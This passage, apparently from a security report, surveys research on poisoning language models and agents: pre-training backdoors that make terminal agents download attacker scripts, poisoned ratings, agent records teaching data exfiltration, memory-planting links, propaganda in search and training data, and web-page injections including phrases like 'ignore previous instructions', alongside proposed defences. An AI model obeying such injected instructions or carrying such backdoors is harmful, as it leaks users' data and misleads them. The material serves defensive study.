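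Writing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and of limited use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. Some reports have overstated the result, including *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech article on propaganda from Centrum.cz, which claims that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size. The experiment tested whether models respond to a trigger, not whether they learn to treat a claim as true.

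### Whether later training removes the effect

After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on example conversations, then usually train it to prefer better answers over worse ones. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for models of up to 7 billion parameters, then put the models through both stages. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. Two made the model respond to a trigger, one by writing gibberish and the other by repeating a private prompt. The third made it favour one product or false fact over another. The fourth, which was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist. The gibberish attack persisted when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

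After pre-training, agents get further training in using tools. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a study involving several Anthropic researchers, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. They poisoned only the pre-training data, linking a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation that an attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request.

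These are the shares of test prompts that produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts, after all the clean training:

| Parameters | Folder path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A single attempt would succeed less often. Models trained without poison never produced the command. The poisoned documents behind these figures stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as software update notes. When the documents instead imitated chats in which an assistant ran the command, the figure for the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean example chats overwrite a learned reply pattern more easily than a learned "fact". This makes filtering harder, because poisoned prose is harder to spot than a fake chat.

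A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 in a single training run, and the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. They didn't report a similar test for the more effective folder path. In August 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautioned that the 250-document result didn't prove that so few documents could install a complex data-theft policy in a frontier model. The October experiment shows that a harmful action can survive agent training, but it doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to plant one.

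Findings conflict on whether larger or smaller models keep more of the effect of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments favouring one company over a rival. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean data, the preference was 54.0% in the poisoned model and 51.3% in an unpoisoned one. Smaller models kept more of the effect in this experiment, but Hu and colleagues found the opposite. The two experiments used different behaviours, wording and later training, and neither included a model near the size of current commercial ones.

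Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage from larger amounts of poison and didn't test backdoors. They found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly follows

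Δ(ε) ≈ *C* ε^*a*

where ε is the poisoned share of the data. Both *C* and *a* changed with model size and training time, so a developer can't measure the curve on a small model and use it to set a safe limit for a large one.

### Scam addresses as evidence of contamination

Most outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training data, but they can look for traces of it in the model's answers. One example is the scam addresses described earlier, which models wrote into code without searching the web. Chen and colleagues estimated the age of the unreported scam sites from the training data of the models they first tested, which ended before August 2024.

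From the address alone, researchers can't tell which page the model learned it from, how many copies there were, or whether the scammer was targeting models or human programmers. They also can't rule out a coincidence like the Emirati bank domain described earlier, but registration dates can settle some of these cases. If nobody had registered the domain before the training data's cutoff date, the model probably didn't learn it from a working scam site. If someone had, the model could have learned it that way, but the date doesn't prove that it did. If the training data is public, researchers could search it for the address.

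### Propaganda in search results and in training data

The Pravda network, a group of websites republishing pro-Russian material, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence models on a large scale. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European language model, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed over 190 of these sites in February 2024 and that the network published more than 3.6 million articles that year. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, named the tactic "LLM grooming". Its *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* uses the term for any mass production of false stories meant to manipulate models' output, whether models find the stories through search or learn them in training.

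Press coverage has often confused these two routes. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's claims in about a third of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes this to training data in its headline, but quotes a NewsGuard statement that refers to "retrieved data".

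Later audits mostly point to search as the source. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, working from Manchester and Bern. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence of grooming and attribute such references to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little.

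*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, examined 18,263 answers from AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The study attributes the difference mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

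The rates can be much higher on topics chosen for their lack of mainstream coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. GDI, which monitors disinformation, was looking for the worst cases, so this doesn't contradict the 5% from Alyukov and colleagues.

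None of this rules out an effect on training. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supply up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, so governments may be the source of much of what a model learns in a small language. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, relays a Bloomberg report on leaked Russian plans for reference websites built to be scraped into training data, though the plans don't show that the effort succeeded.

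Asking a model the same questions with search on and off would help show whether the claim comes from search results or from training. If the claim disappears without search, the vendor can deal with it by excluding the site from search results. If it remains, the model may have learned it from the propaganda network or from the many other places that repeated it, and changing the search results won't remove it.

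### A screening procedure

Nobody can read a whole pre-training dataset, so screening has to combine several quick checks. The developer should first store each page as crawled, with its hash and the date. If the dataset is a list of addresses, the downloader should reject any file whose hash has changed. This stops split-view poisoning but misses anything that was malicious from the start, and it discards many harmless files. Carlini and colleagues found that only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset matched their original hashes.

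The next check is the domain's history. A domain that expired and changed hands after the page was listed needs a fresh review, and a newly registered one deserves less trust. A lapse alone is weak evidence that the owner changed, since Carlini and colleagues found that two domains that seemed to have been repurchased still belonged to their original owners. Domain history also doesn't help detect a hostile comment on a respectable site or scam documentation on GitHub.

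Provenance labels help with comments if developers label individual passages instead of whole pages. On the hotel page from the earlier example, labels would separate the owner's description from guests' reviews. The developer could then drop the reviews, filter them more strictly or include fewer of them. Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and flagging new user-written text. Labels don't show whether a site's owner is honest, and dropping all user-written text would remove good answers on programming forums.

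A source cap limits how much text one site can contribute, which works against a single prolific site but not against a network. If 250 documents were spread over 190 sites, each site would hold fewer than two on average, so any workable cap would let them in. The cap should therefore treat sites with the same owner or largely the same text as one source. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) notes that the Pravda network copies its material from elsewhere, which would make it vulnerable to such a cap. However, a strict cap on state media could remove much of the available text in a small language.

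Filters should then check the text itself for hidden passages, instructions addressed to AI systems, fake chat transcripts and addresses on lists of known scams. They would miss the prose that worked best for Hu and colleagues, and scams that nobody has reported. They might also delete security articles that quote an attack to explain it.

*TildeOpen LLM* describes a developer that removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and also filtered Russian-language text by topic. The second filter is useful because propaganda spreads beyond its original sites. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, had trained coders label 2,183 search results in nine languages, and found that a domain blocklist missed most of the pages supporting Russian propaganda narratives. The best language model did better, with an F1 score of 0.73. This score combines precision *P*, the share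 of flagged pages that are really propaganda, with recall *R*, the share of propaganda pages that the model flags:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

Smaller models often mistook a page about a narrative for one that endorsed it.

A filter that misses a few documents may not be good enough when an attack needs only a few. If *n* poisoned documents must get through and the filter catches a share *R* of them, the attacker has to place about

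*n* ÷ (1 − *R*)

documents. For 250 documents, a filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. Either makes the attack more expensive and easier to notice, but a network that publishes millions of articles a year could afford both. The formula also assumes that the filter misses documents at random. An attacker who can run the filter, as anyone can with the published tools behind open datasets, could keep only the documents that pass.

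Some poison will get through, so the developer needs a record of which documents came from each source, which dataset versions contain them, and which models were trained on those versions. When a source turns out to be hostile, the developer can remove its pages, near-copies and rewritten versions from the next dataset and test existing models for the suspected behaviour. The record helps only after someone has noticed that the source is hostile, and deleting a page does not remove its influence from a trained model. In tests by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the backdoor tested by Hu and colleagues largely survived clean agent training. Retraining from scratch without the source is the surest remedy, but it is very expensive.

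Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. Their poisoned agent still had to download a script from the attacker's server, so a strict egress allow-list would have blocked the download unless the attacker had put the script on an approved site.

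## Keeping injected content out of fine-tuning data and memory

A page that pre-training filters reject can still influence a model if someone asks an assistant to read it. Developers fine-tune models on conversations, users' ratings and records of what agents did, any of which may contain text from the page or an answer that the page shaped. Someone who publishes an ordinary web page can therefore reach these later stages of training if the developer's data includes what its assistants read and did on the live web. Hu and colleagues argue that web publishers can't reach these stages, which is true when a developer commissions every example.

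Take the page comparing conference hotels, with its hidden instruction. It could reach a later model in five ways:

| Route | What the developer copies | Who could notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | The request, the answer and perhaps the page | A reviewer, if the record includes the page | Plausible |
| Ratings | A prompt, an answer and a vote | The vendor, by comparing accounts and prompts | Demonstrated on small models with simulated votes |
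| Records of agents' actions | The page and what the agent did after reading it | A developer who reads the records | Demonstrated on two benchmarks |
| Reinforcement learning on the live web | Possibly no text; the score changes the model directly | A developer who logs pages and requests during training | Conjectured, with related experiments |
| Synthetic data | What a model wrote after reading the page | Hardly anyone, once the page is gone | Partly demonstrated |

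### Stored conversations

The vendor's terms determine whether a stored conversation can be used for training. In late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained on some conversations from personal accounts, let users opt out, and excluded business customers' data by default. Those terms may have changed since.

Users can't tell from the default setting what counts as part of the conversation. Their message and the answer normally count, but a page the assistant fetched, an uploaded file and mail from a connected account may each follow a different rule, so a useful policy has to name all three. It also has to cover copies, because a vendor could exclude a user's mail from training and still keep an answer that quotes it.

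Answers can also carry over text from fetched pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that research agents keep returning to the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages for common topics. Adding as few as 13 words to one such page could be enough for the agents to retrieve the attacker's text in 57–76% of runs and cite it in 38–51% of reports. Simple anomaly detectors did not reliably find the added text or its effects. The experiment did not extend to training on the reports, but a vendor that did so would teach its next model the attacker's claim in the assistant's own words, with a citation.

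### Poisoning through ratings

Many chat products let users vote an answer up or down, and vendors periodically use the votes to update their models. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who has only an ordinary account. Such a user can't write the model's answers, so the attack gets the model to write them:

1. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true answer for heads or a false one for tails.
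2. The attacker votes the false answer up and the true one down.
3. The vendor trains on these votes together with everyone else's.

Most of the tests used a training method called KTO, which learns from single votes. For a prompt *x*, an answer *y* and a vote *f* of 1 or −1, it minimises the average of

1 − σ( *f* β [ *r*(*x*, *y*) − *z*₀(*x*) ] ), where *r*(*x*, *y*) = log( π(*y*|*x*) ÷ π_ref(*y*|*x*) ).

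Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed copy from before training, so *r* measures how much more likely the answer has become. *z*₀ measures how far the model has drifted from the copy on that prompt. β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. An upvote raises *r* and a downvote lowers it. The coin flip matters because the attacker can't reward an answer that never appears, and rewarding one that always appears changes nothing.

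Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. They then asked the model about the same subjects without mentioning a coin.

| False answer | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open question, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal exists | 5% | 65% | No effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No effect |
| Code that skips a security check | – | 53% | 60% |

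The multiple-choice results make the attack look stronger than it would be in a chat. When the researchers asked what the animal was without offering choices, the model's answers still reflected its earlier training, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The insecure code was easier to teach, probably because the model could already write it and only had to learn to choose it more often. The code turned off the check that a program is connected to the real server, which would let an attacker intercept the traffic.

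Mixing in other users' votes gave little protection. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The training method made more difference. Under DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the reported effect was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the effect under KTO, but it looks much weaker.

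The researchers created the votes themselves instead of submitting them through a commercial product, where the vendor might discard hundreds of coin-flip prompts from one account. Varying the wording didn't weaken the attack, and it would make the prompts harder to spot. Nobody has shown that votes can teach a model to recommend a particular web address, although the code result makes it plausible. Honest votes might also help a hostile page if users like an answer without knowing that the page distorted it, but that is conjecture.

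### Poisoning the records of agents' actions

Developers often train a small agent, the student, on records of a more capable one, the teacher. A record lists what the teacher saw at each step and what it did next. If the teacher follows malicious instructions in a web page while collecting records, the student is trained on an example of following them.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) called this environment poisoning in *Malice in Agentland* and tested it in two settings. In τ-Bench, where an agent uses a shop's customer-service tools, they planted the instruction in the output of a fake compliance-logging tool. In WebArena, a set of test websites, they hid it in the HTML of pages the teacher visited. In both, the instruction was for the agent to send the user's data or task to an outside server.

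The web version had to pass quality control. Explorer agents running on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model browsed the sites. A second agent inferred the goal of each series of steps, and a third kept only the series that made sense for their goals. Of the about 54,000 examples that remained, 1,242 contained the attack.

| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
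| Poisoned examples | 200 of 4,000 (5%) | 1,242 of 54,000 (2.3%) |
| Attack success before training | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after training | 100% | 91.7% |
| Tasks completed before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Tasks completed after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |

The test used the same injected text as the training records, so the student had learned to obey one specific instruction. The attacker would still have to show the finished agent that instruction, for example by leaving it on the page. The rise from 17% and 41% shows that the student became more vulnerable, but the poisoned records may not explain all of it. Before training, the web student could barely complete a task, and an agent that learns to use its tools also gets better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. A student trained on clean records would be a fairer comparison than an untrained one.

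A developer tracking the usual measures would have seen an improvement, since the poisoned students completed far more tasks than before. Screening the records helped in only one case. AprielGuard, the best of four safety models on the web records, flagged 69.3% of the poisoned examples and no clean ones. At that rate, about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would remain (Boisvert and colleagues give 372). Two of the other models caught nothing in either setting. On the τ-Bench records, the model with the highest catch rate flagged 20.8% of the poisoned examples, but it also flagged half of the clean ones because they contained addresses and card numbers.

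The remaining examples could well be enough for the attack to work. In a related test, the researchers put poisoned records directly into the training data. The web attack began to work at 225 examples and succeeded 99.1% of the time at 454. The τ-Bench attack had a sharp threshold, with no effect at 40 examples, a 1% success rate at 80, and 97.1% at 100. These records contained a different trigger, so the numbers may not carry over exactly to environment poisoning. But they suggest that a filter that removes only half of the poisoned examples could stop an attack near the threshold and make no difference to a larger one.

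A model that has learned such behaviour may carry it out without a hostile page. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to send out a secret whenever it had access to a command line, then answer the user normally. They wrote the training data themselves, so their experiment does not show how easily an outsider could get such data into somebody else's model.

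### Reinforcement learning with live web access

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the model searches the web during an attempt, every page it opens becomes part of the training environment, even though nobody added it to a dataset.

A hostile page would have to make the model do something harmful during an attempt that still scores well. Suppose the task is to find a hotel with rooms on certain dates, and the model finds the right hotel but also sends the dates to the page's owner. A program that checks only the hotel's name rewards the whole attempt, including the leak.

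There appears to be no published experiment that poisons search results during reinforcement learning. In the closest study, Boisvert and colleagues took a student model that already had a backdoor and trained it with three rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding only task completion. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success stayed at about 99.7%. The trigger never appeared during these rounds, so nothing penalised the backdoor behaviour.

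Two other papers describe backdoors planted during reinforcement learning by attackers with different powers. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) poisons only the prompts in training where a fixed rule scores the answers, and reports almost no effect on ordinary performance. *Fox in the Henhouse*, another ICML paper, studies attacks on developers who train alongside agents supplied by someone else. Its attack's success rate peaked above 90% with 3% of the data corrupted. Someone who owns a web page controls neither the prompts nor the other agents, so these results make an attack through a web page more plausible but don't demonstrate one.

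Hostile text can also do the opposite and train a model to resist. *ToolHazard* (2026) scores an attempt τ as

*R*(τ) = *R*_task(τ) − *R*_injected(τ),

so an agent that completes the task but also obeys the planted instruction loses the credit it earned. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training environments with injected text in search results and in data from connected services such as Gmail. The subtraction works because the developer planted the instruction and can check whether the model followed it. On the live web, nobody has told the scoring program what to look for.

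Developers can narrow this gap by running the attempts against saved copies of pages, which they can screen beforehand and inspect if something goes wrong. The copies go out of date, though, and a model trained only on them gets less practice with the live web. If a task needs live pages, the training program should at least log every page and request, and give no credit to an attempt that contacted a site the task didn't require.

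### Synthetic data

A developer may have one model read web pages and write questions and answers about them, then train another model on the result. The pages usually aren't stored with the data, so if one of them influenced the first model's writing, a reviewer sees only fluent text from a trusted model. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes such an attack, in which text injected into reference material steers a model that writes synthetic training data.

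Reading synthetic text more carefully may not be enough to keep poisoned examples out of fine-tuning data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) fine-tuned models including GPT-4.1 and OLMo-2 on poisoned data that other models had written, and reports that the poison can survive dataset-level defences. Mixing in clean data could weaken it. Because inspection may miss the poison, the developer also needs to trace each example to its sources by storing the addresses and hashes of the pages that were in the writing model's context. If a page later turns out to be hostile, the developer can find everything a model wrote after reading it, including examples that never mention the page.

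### How planted memories differ from training

Persistent memory can bring a page's text into later conversations without any training. *Zombie Agents* (2026), which is unrelated to Radware's ZombieAgent attack, describes an agent's state as a pair

*S* = (θ, *M*),

where θ stands for the model's weights and *M* for its memory. After each conversation, the software may add something to *M* while θ stays the same. The paper treats this writing step as the main point of attack, because it turns text from a single conversation into something the agent keeps.

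A note planted in an assistant's memory takes effect in the next conversation that reads it. It normally affects one user, who can find it in the settings and delete it. Poisoned training data has no effect until the vendor releases a model trained on it, but it may then affect all of that model's users, and they cannot remove it.

Companies already plant such notes to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of web addresses in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to write to an assistant's memory. Most were in prefilled-prompt links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" or similar. Clicking the button asks the assistant to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or the best in its field. Some of the prompts put whole passages of advertising into memory. The companies included health and finance sites and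 a security vendor, and Microsoft found no criminals among them. Free tools generate the buttons, so site owners need no particular skill to add them.

Microsoft's count of attempts shows that the practice is real, but its influence on users is unknown. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many notes the assistants saved or how many recommendations changed. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot.

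The harm could spread beyond the company's own pages. Microsoft points out that many of these sites also have comments or forums. An assistant that remembers the site as authoritative may give more weight to a stranger's comment there, including a hostile one.

Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and clear the memory after clicking a doubtful link. Administrators can search mail, Teams messages and click records for links to assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". This search will also return harmless links, since people ask assistants to cite sources, and it will miss instructions hidden in a page or document. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. That may expose a planted note, but the model could just as easily give a plausible reason that omits it.

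It is better to intervene before a note is saved. The software can block saving while the context contains a fetched page or a prompt that came from a link, unless the user confirms the exact wording. It should also store a label with each note giving its source, and show it in the settings, so that "prefers quiet hotels" appears with the date and the user's own message, and "hotels.example is the best source" appears with the page it came from. This would be less convenient for users, because the assistant couldn't save a useful fact from a document they had shared without asking them first.

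Deleting a note may not undo its effects, because some agents turn records of past tasks into skills, the reusable instructions described earlier. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026), an attacker who supplied 10% of the supporting records got poison into the finished skill 91.0% of the time on one skill-building system and 61.5% on another. The paper did not measure whether an agent then did harm with the skill. *SkillJack* (2026) examines whether such skills persist after someone deletes the record they came from. A vendor should assume that they can, and should link each skill to its source records so that deleting a record flags the skills built from it.

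A planted note can also affect training. If it makes an assistant recommend one hotel site for months, and the vendor trains a new model on those conversations, the model may learn the preference even though the records contain neither the note nor the page it came from. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the vendor could prevent it by attaching to each conversation a list of the notes the assistant had read.

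### A hypothetical calculation

Suppose a vendor stores *N* = 1,000,000 conversations a day for possible training. One in five contains a fetched page (*p* = 0.2), and 1 in 10,000 of those pages is hostile (*h* = 0.0001). A filter catches a share *R* = 0.9 of the hostile pages. All four numbers are invented for the exercise. The number of hostile pages entering the data each day is

*N* × *p* × *h* × (1 − *R*) = 1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 2.

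The filter would reduce the number of attackers' pages that get through from 20 a day to two, or 730 a year. Comparing that total with the 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor in pre-training would be misleading, because those documents all taught the same behaviour, whereas pages from unconnected attackers would mostly teach different things.

The assistant would obey the injected instructions in few of these conversations. If it followed instructions on hostile pages 0.2% of the time, as Claude Opus 5 did in one benchmark, the unfiltered data would gain about 15 examples of obedience a year. The filter would cut that to one or two, provided it caught those conversations as often as the rest.

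An attacker can ask the assistant to read a hostile page repeatedly rather than wait for other users to visit it. With 50 accounts each making ten requests a day, they would add 500 copies daily, or 50 after the filter. The average rate of hostile pages is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, which depends on how much one person can contribute.

### Cleaning the data before fine-tuning

The developer can start by masking fetched text, so that the model reads it during training but doesn't learn to write it. For a record made of tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the training program minimises

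*L* = −Σ *m*ᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) ÷ Σ *m*ᵢ,

where *m*ᵢ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to produce and 0 for the rest. For the conversation about hotels, the mask might look like this:

| Part of the record | Who wrote it | *m* |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this page" | The user | 0 |
| The hotel page with its hidden instruction | The page's owner | 0 |
| The call that fetched the page | The model | 1 |
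| A request that sends mail to the page's owner | The model, on the page's instruction | Exclude the session |
| The summary | The model | 1 |
| A link in the summary, copied from the page | The page's owner | 0 |

Masking has little downside, but it can't stop the attack on agents' records. The harmful action in that attack is the model's own output, so it has *m* = 1, and the masked page remains in the context. Training on the session would teach the model to take that action when it sees the page, so the whole session has to be excluded.

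The developer should therefore exclude any session in which a classifier flagged injected text, an egress control blocked a request, or the user reported something odd. A blocked request is especially useful evidence because it records what the model tried to do, even if the page looked harmless. Excluding only the flagged step would keep later steps that may depend on it.

This also removes the conversations in which the model met a hostile page and handled it well. The developer can use those separately, in training that penalises the model for obeying injected instructions, as in ToolHazard, which built 1,040 training samples from planted attacks. Learning automatically from flagged sessions is risky. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who submits a genuine attack so that the defence draws too broad a rule from it, then keeps blocking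 the attack but also refuses legitimate work. Somebody should test each new rule on ordinary sessions before it takes effect.

The next step is to cap how much each source can contribute. The source of a fetched page is its domain, or the individual author on sites that host other people's text. The source of a vote or conversation is the account. A cap of five pages per domain per day would limit the attacker with 50 accounts to five copies instead of 500. A cap of five votes per account would force someone who needs 100 poisoned votes to run 20 accounts. Accounts that vote on nearly identical prompts should share one cap. Popular sites will also hit these limits through ordinary use, so the model will get less of their content than its users do.

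The developer should then fine-tune two copies of the model, one with the conversation data and one without, keeping everything else the same. The comparison needs to cover the behaviour an attacker would want, such as which sites each copy recommends, which addresses it writes into code and where it sends requests. General benchmarks aren't enough. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, the model learned falsehoods while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. The developer should train each version several times, because even runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. Even then, the comparison will miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't among the test prompts.

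Finally, the developer needs a way to remove the data's influence from the model. As with pre-training data, deleting the record isn't enough, and further training is an unreliable remedy. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in τ-Bench and every time in WebArena. It is safer to keep a copy of the model from before it was trained on conversation data, along with a list of the sessions, pages and accounts that supplied the data for each later version. The developer can then return to the earlier model, drop the bad source and repeat the fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than repeating pre-training.

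## Testing a system and monitoring it in use

Any of these safeguards can fail without the user noticing, because a leak may not change the answer on screen. So the vendor has to test the whole system before release and monitor it afterwards. To make the tests realistic, the vendor needs to know what agents encounter on the web.

### What injected pages contain

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and used a program to search for them. More than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless, since tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. A partly manual review left 12,075 injections on 285 hosts and 9,676 pages, or about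 one page in every 124,000 searched.

Another 3,312 injections came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The table groups the combined 15,387 injections by aim, and some have more than one.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Output random numbers |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
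| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the task and do something else |
| Promoting a product, site or person | 1,521 | 139 | Treat this page as the authoritative source |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

Only four of the 13 attempted thefts targeted secrets, and the other nine targeted the system prompt. Most of the other injections came from site owners who were annoyed by crawlers or wanted publicity. About four-fifths of the injections in Common Crawl came from site owners, and 1.8% came from comments and other posts by visitors.

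The search method limits what these figures can show. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections are instructions to replace the model's task, but they had searched for phrases that do that. Their search would probably have missed the email in the EchoLeak attack, which never mentioned AI, and the rewordings that worked on GPT-4o. It also missed text in images, most text in other languages, and pages that a server shows only to AI visitors. The results are good evidence that crude attempts at theft are rare on public pages, but they give little indication of how common careful attempts are.

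Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, used Gemini to assess whether each passage seemed out of place, and had people review the results. Google found pranks, search promotion, attempts to keep AI systems away, and harmless requests to add context to a summary. The few attempts to steal data were simple, and its published example was a site author's experiment. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the increase could be only a few pages.

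The mix of injections looks more dangerous in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), which draws on the security vendor's traffic data. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of its cases, whereas about 1% of the injections found by Khodayari and colleagues contained destructive commands. Unit 42 gives percentages without totals, and a security company's data probably contains more malicious sites than a general crawl. Its most elaborate case was a page selling "military glasses" that contained 24 differently disguised attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad checker.

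Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether injections from the web work by giving 13 models 100 pages to summarise, each in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, and 0.2% with the server's raw response. Small models given plain text followed it most often, in 8.0% of runs. Some of the difference between formats comes from failed runs, because about a fifth of the HTML inputs and a quarter of the raw ones produced errors, mostly by overflowing the model's context window. But converting a page to plain text also removes the markup that shows a sentence was invisible, so software should delete hidden elements before the conversion.

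### Payment scams and tools for sale

Some people write injections for money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), by the security vendor Zscaler, describes a site posing as documentation for a Python library. The attacker used off-screen text to tell agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and offered human developers the same ways to pay on the visible page. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then ran it in a sandbox on 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

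Zscaler does not report any agent paying outside this test. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, which suggests the money came from earlier frauds. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, nevertheless says the campaigns caused financial losses. One of the sites Zscaler linked to the scam is also on Unit 42's list, so the two vendors' reports partly cover the same activity.

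In August 2026 several news outlets reported that criminals were selling tools for indirect prompt injection. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, and Cybersecurity Dive both relied on Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July. Proofpoint, an email security company, found subscriptions from about $150 a month for programs that put hidden instructions into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. It obtained samples of the programs' output, but doubted that an agent would read the hidden instructions in one of the PDFs because of where the program had put them.

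Proofpoint called the tools experimental, and according to Cybersecurity Dive, it had found no specific attacks that used them. Sellers' claims are weak evidence here, as Rapid7, another security vendor, notes that independent verification is limited for many criminal AI tools. Proofpoint suggests that most criminals have little reason to switch to them while deceiving people still works well.

Because the injections found on the web are mostly blunt, a vendor should also test reworded attacks like those of Rahman and Kim.

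### Planting a marked secret

The most direct test is to give the system something worth stealing and see whether it gets out. A marked secret is an invented value, such as a booking code or an access key, that appears nowhere else. For the user comparing conference hotels, the test could work like this:

1. Create a test account with invented mail, and put a new marked secret in one message for each run.
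2. Make two copies of the hotel page that differ only in the injected text.
3. Give the assistant an ordinary request on each copy, with the same model, settings and tools.
4. Record every network request, including those from the browser and from any messaging app that shows the answer.
5. Count a leak if the mark reaches a server that should not have it.
6. Delete the assistant's memory and start a new session before the next run.

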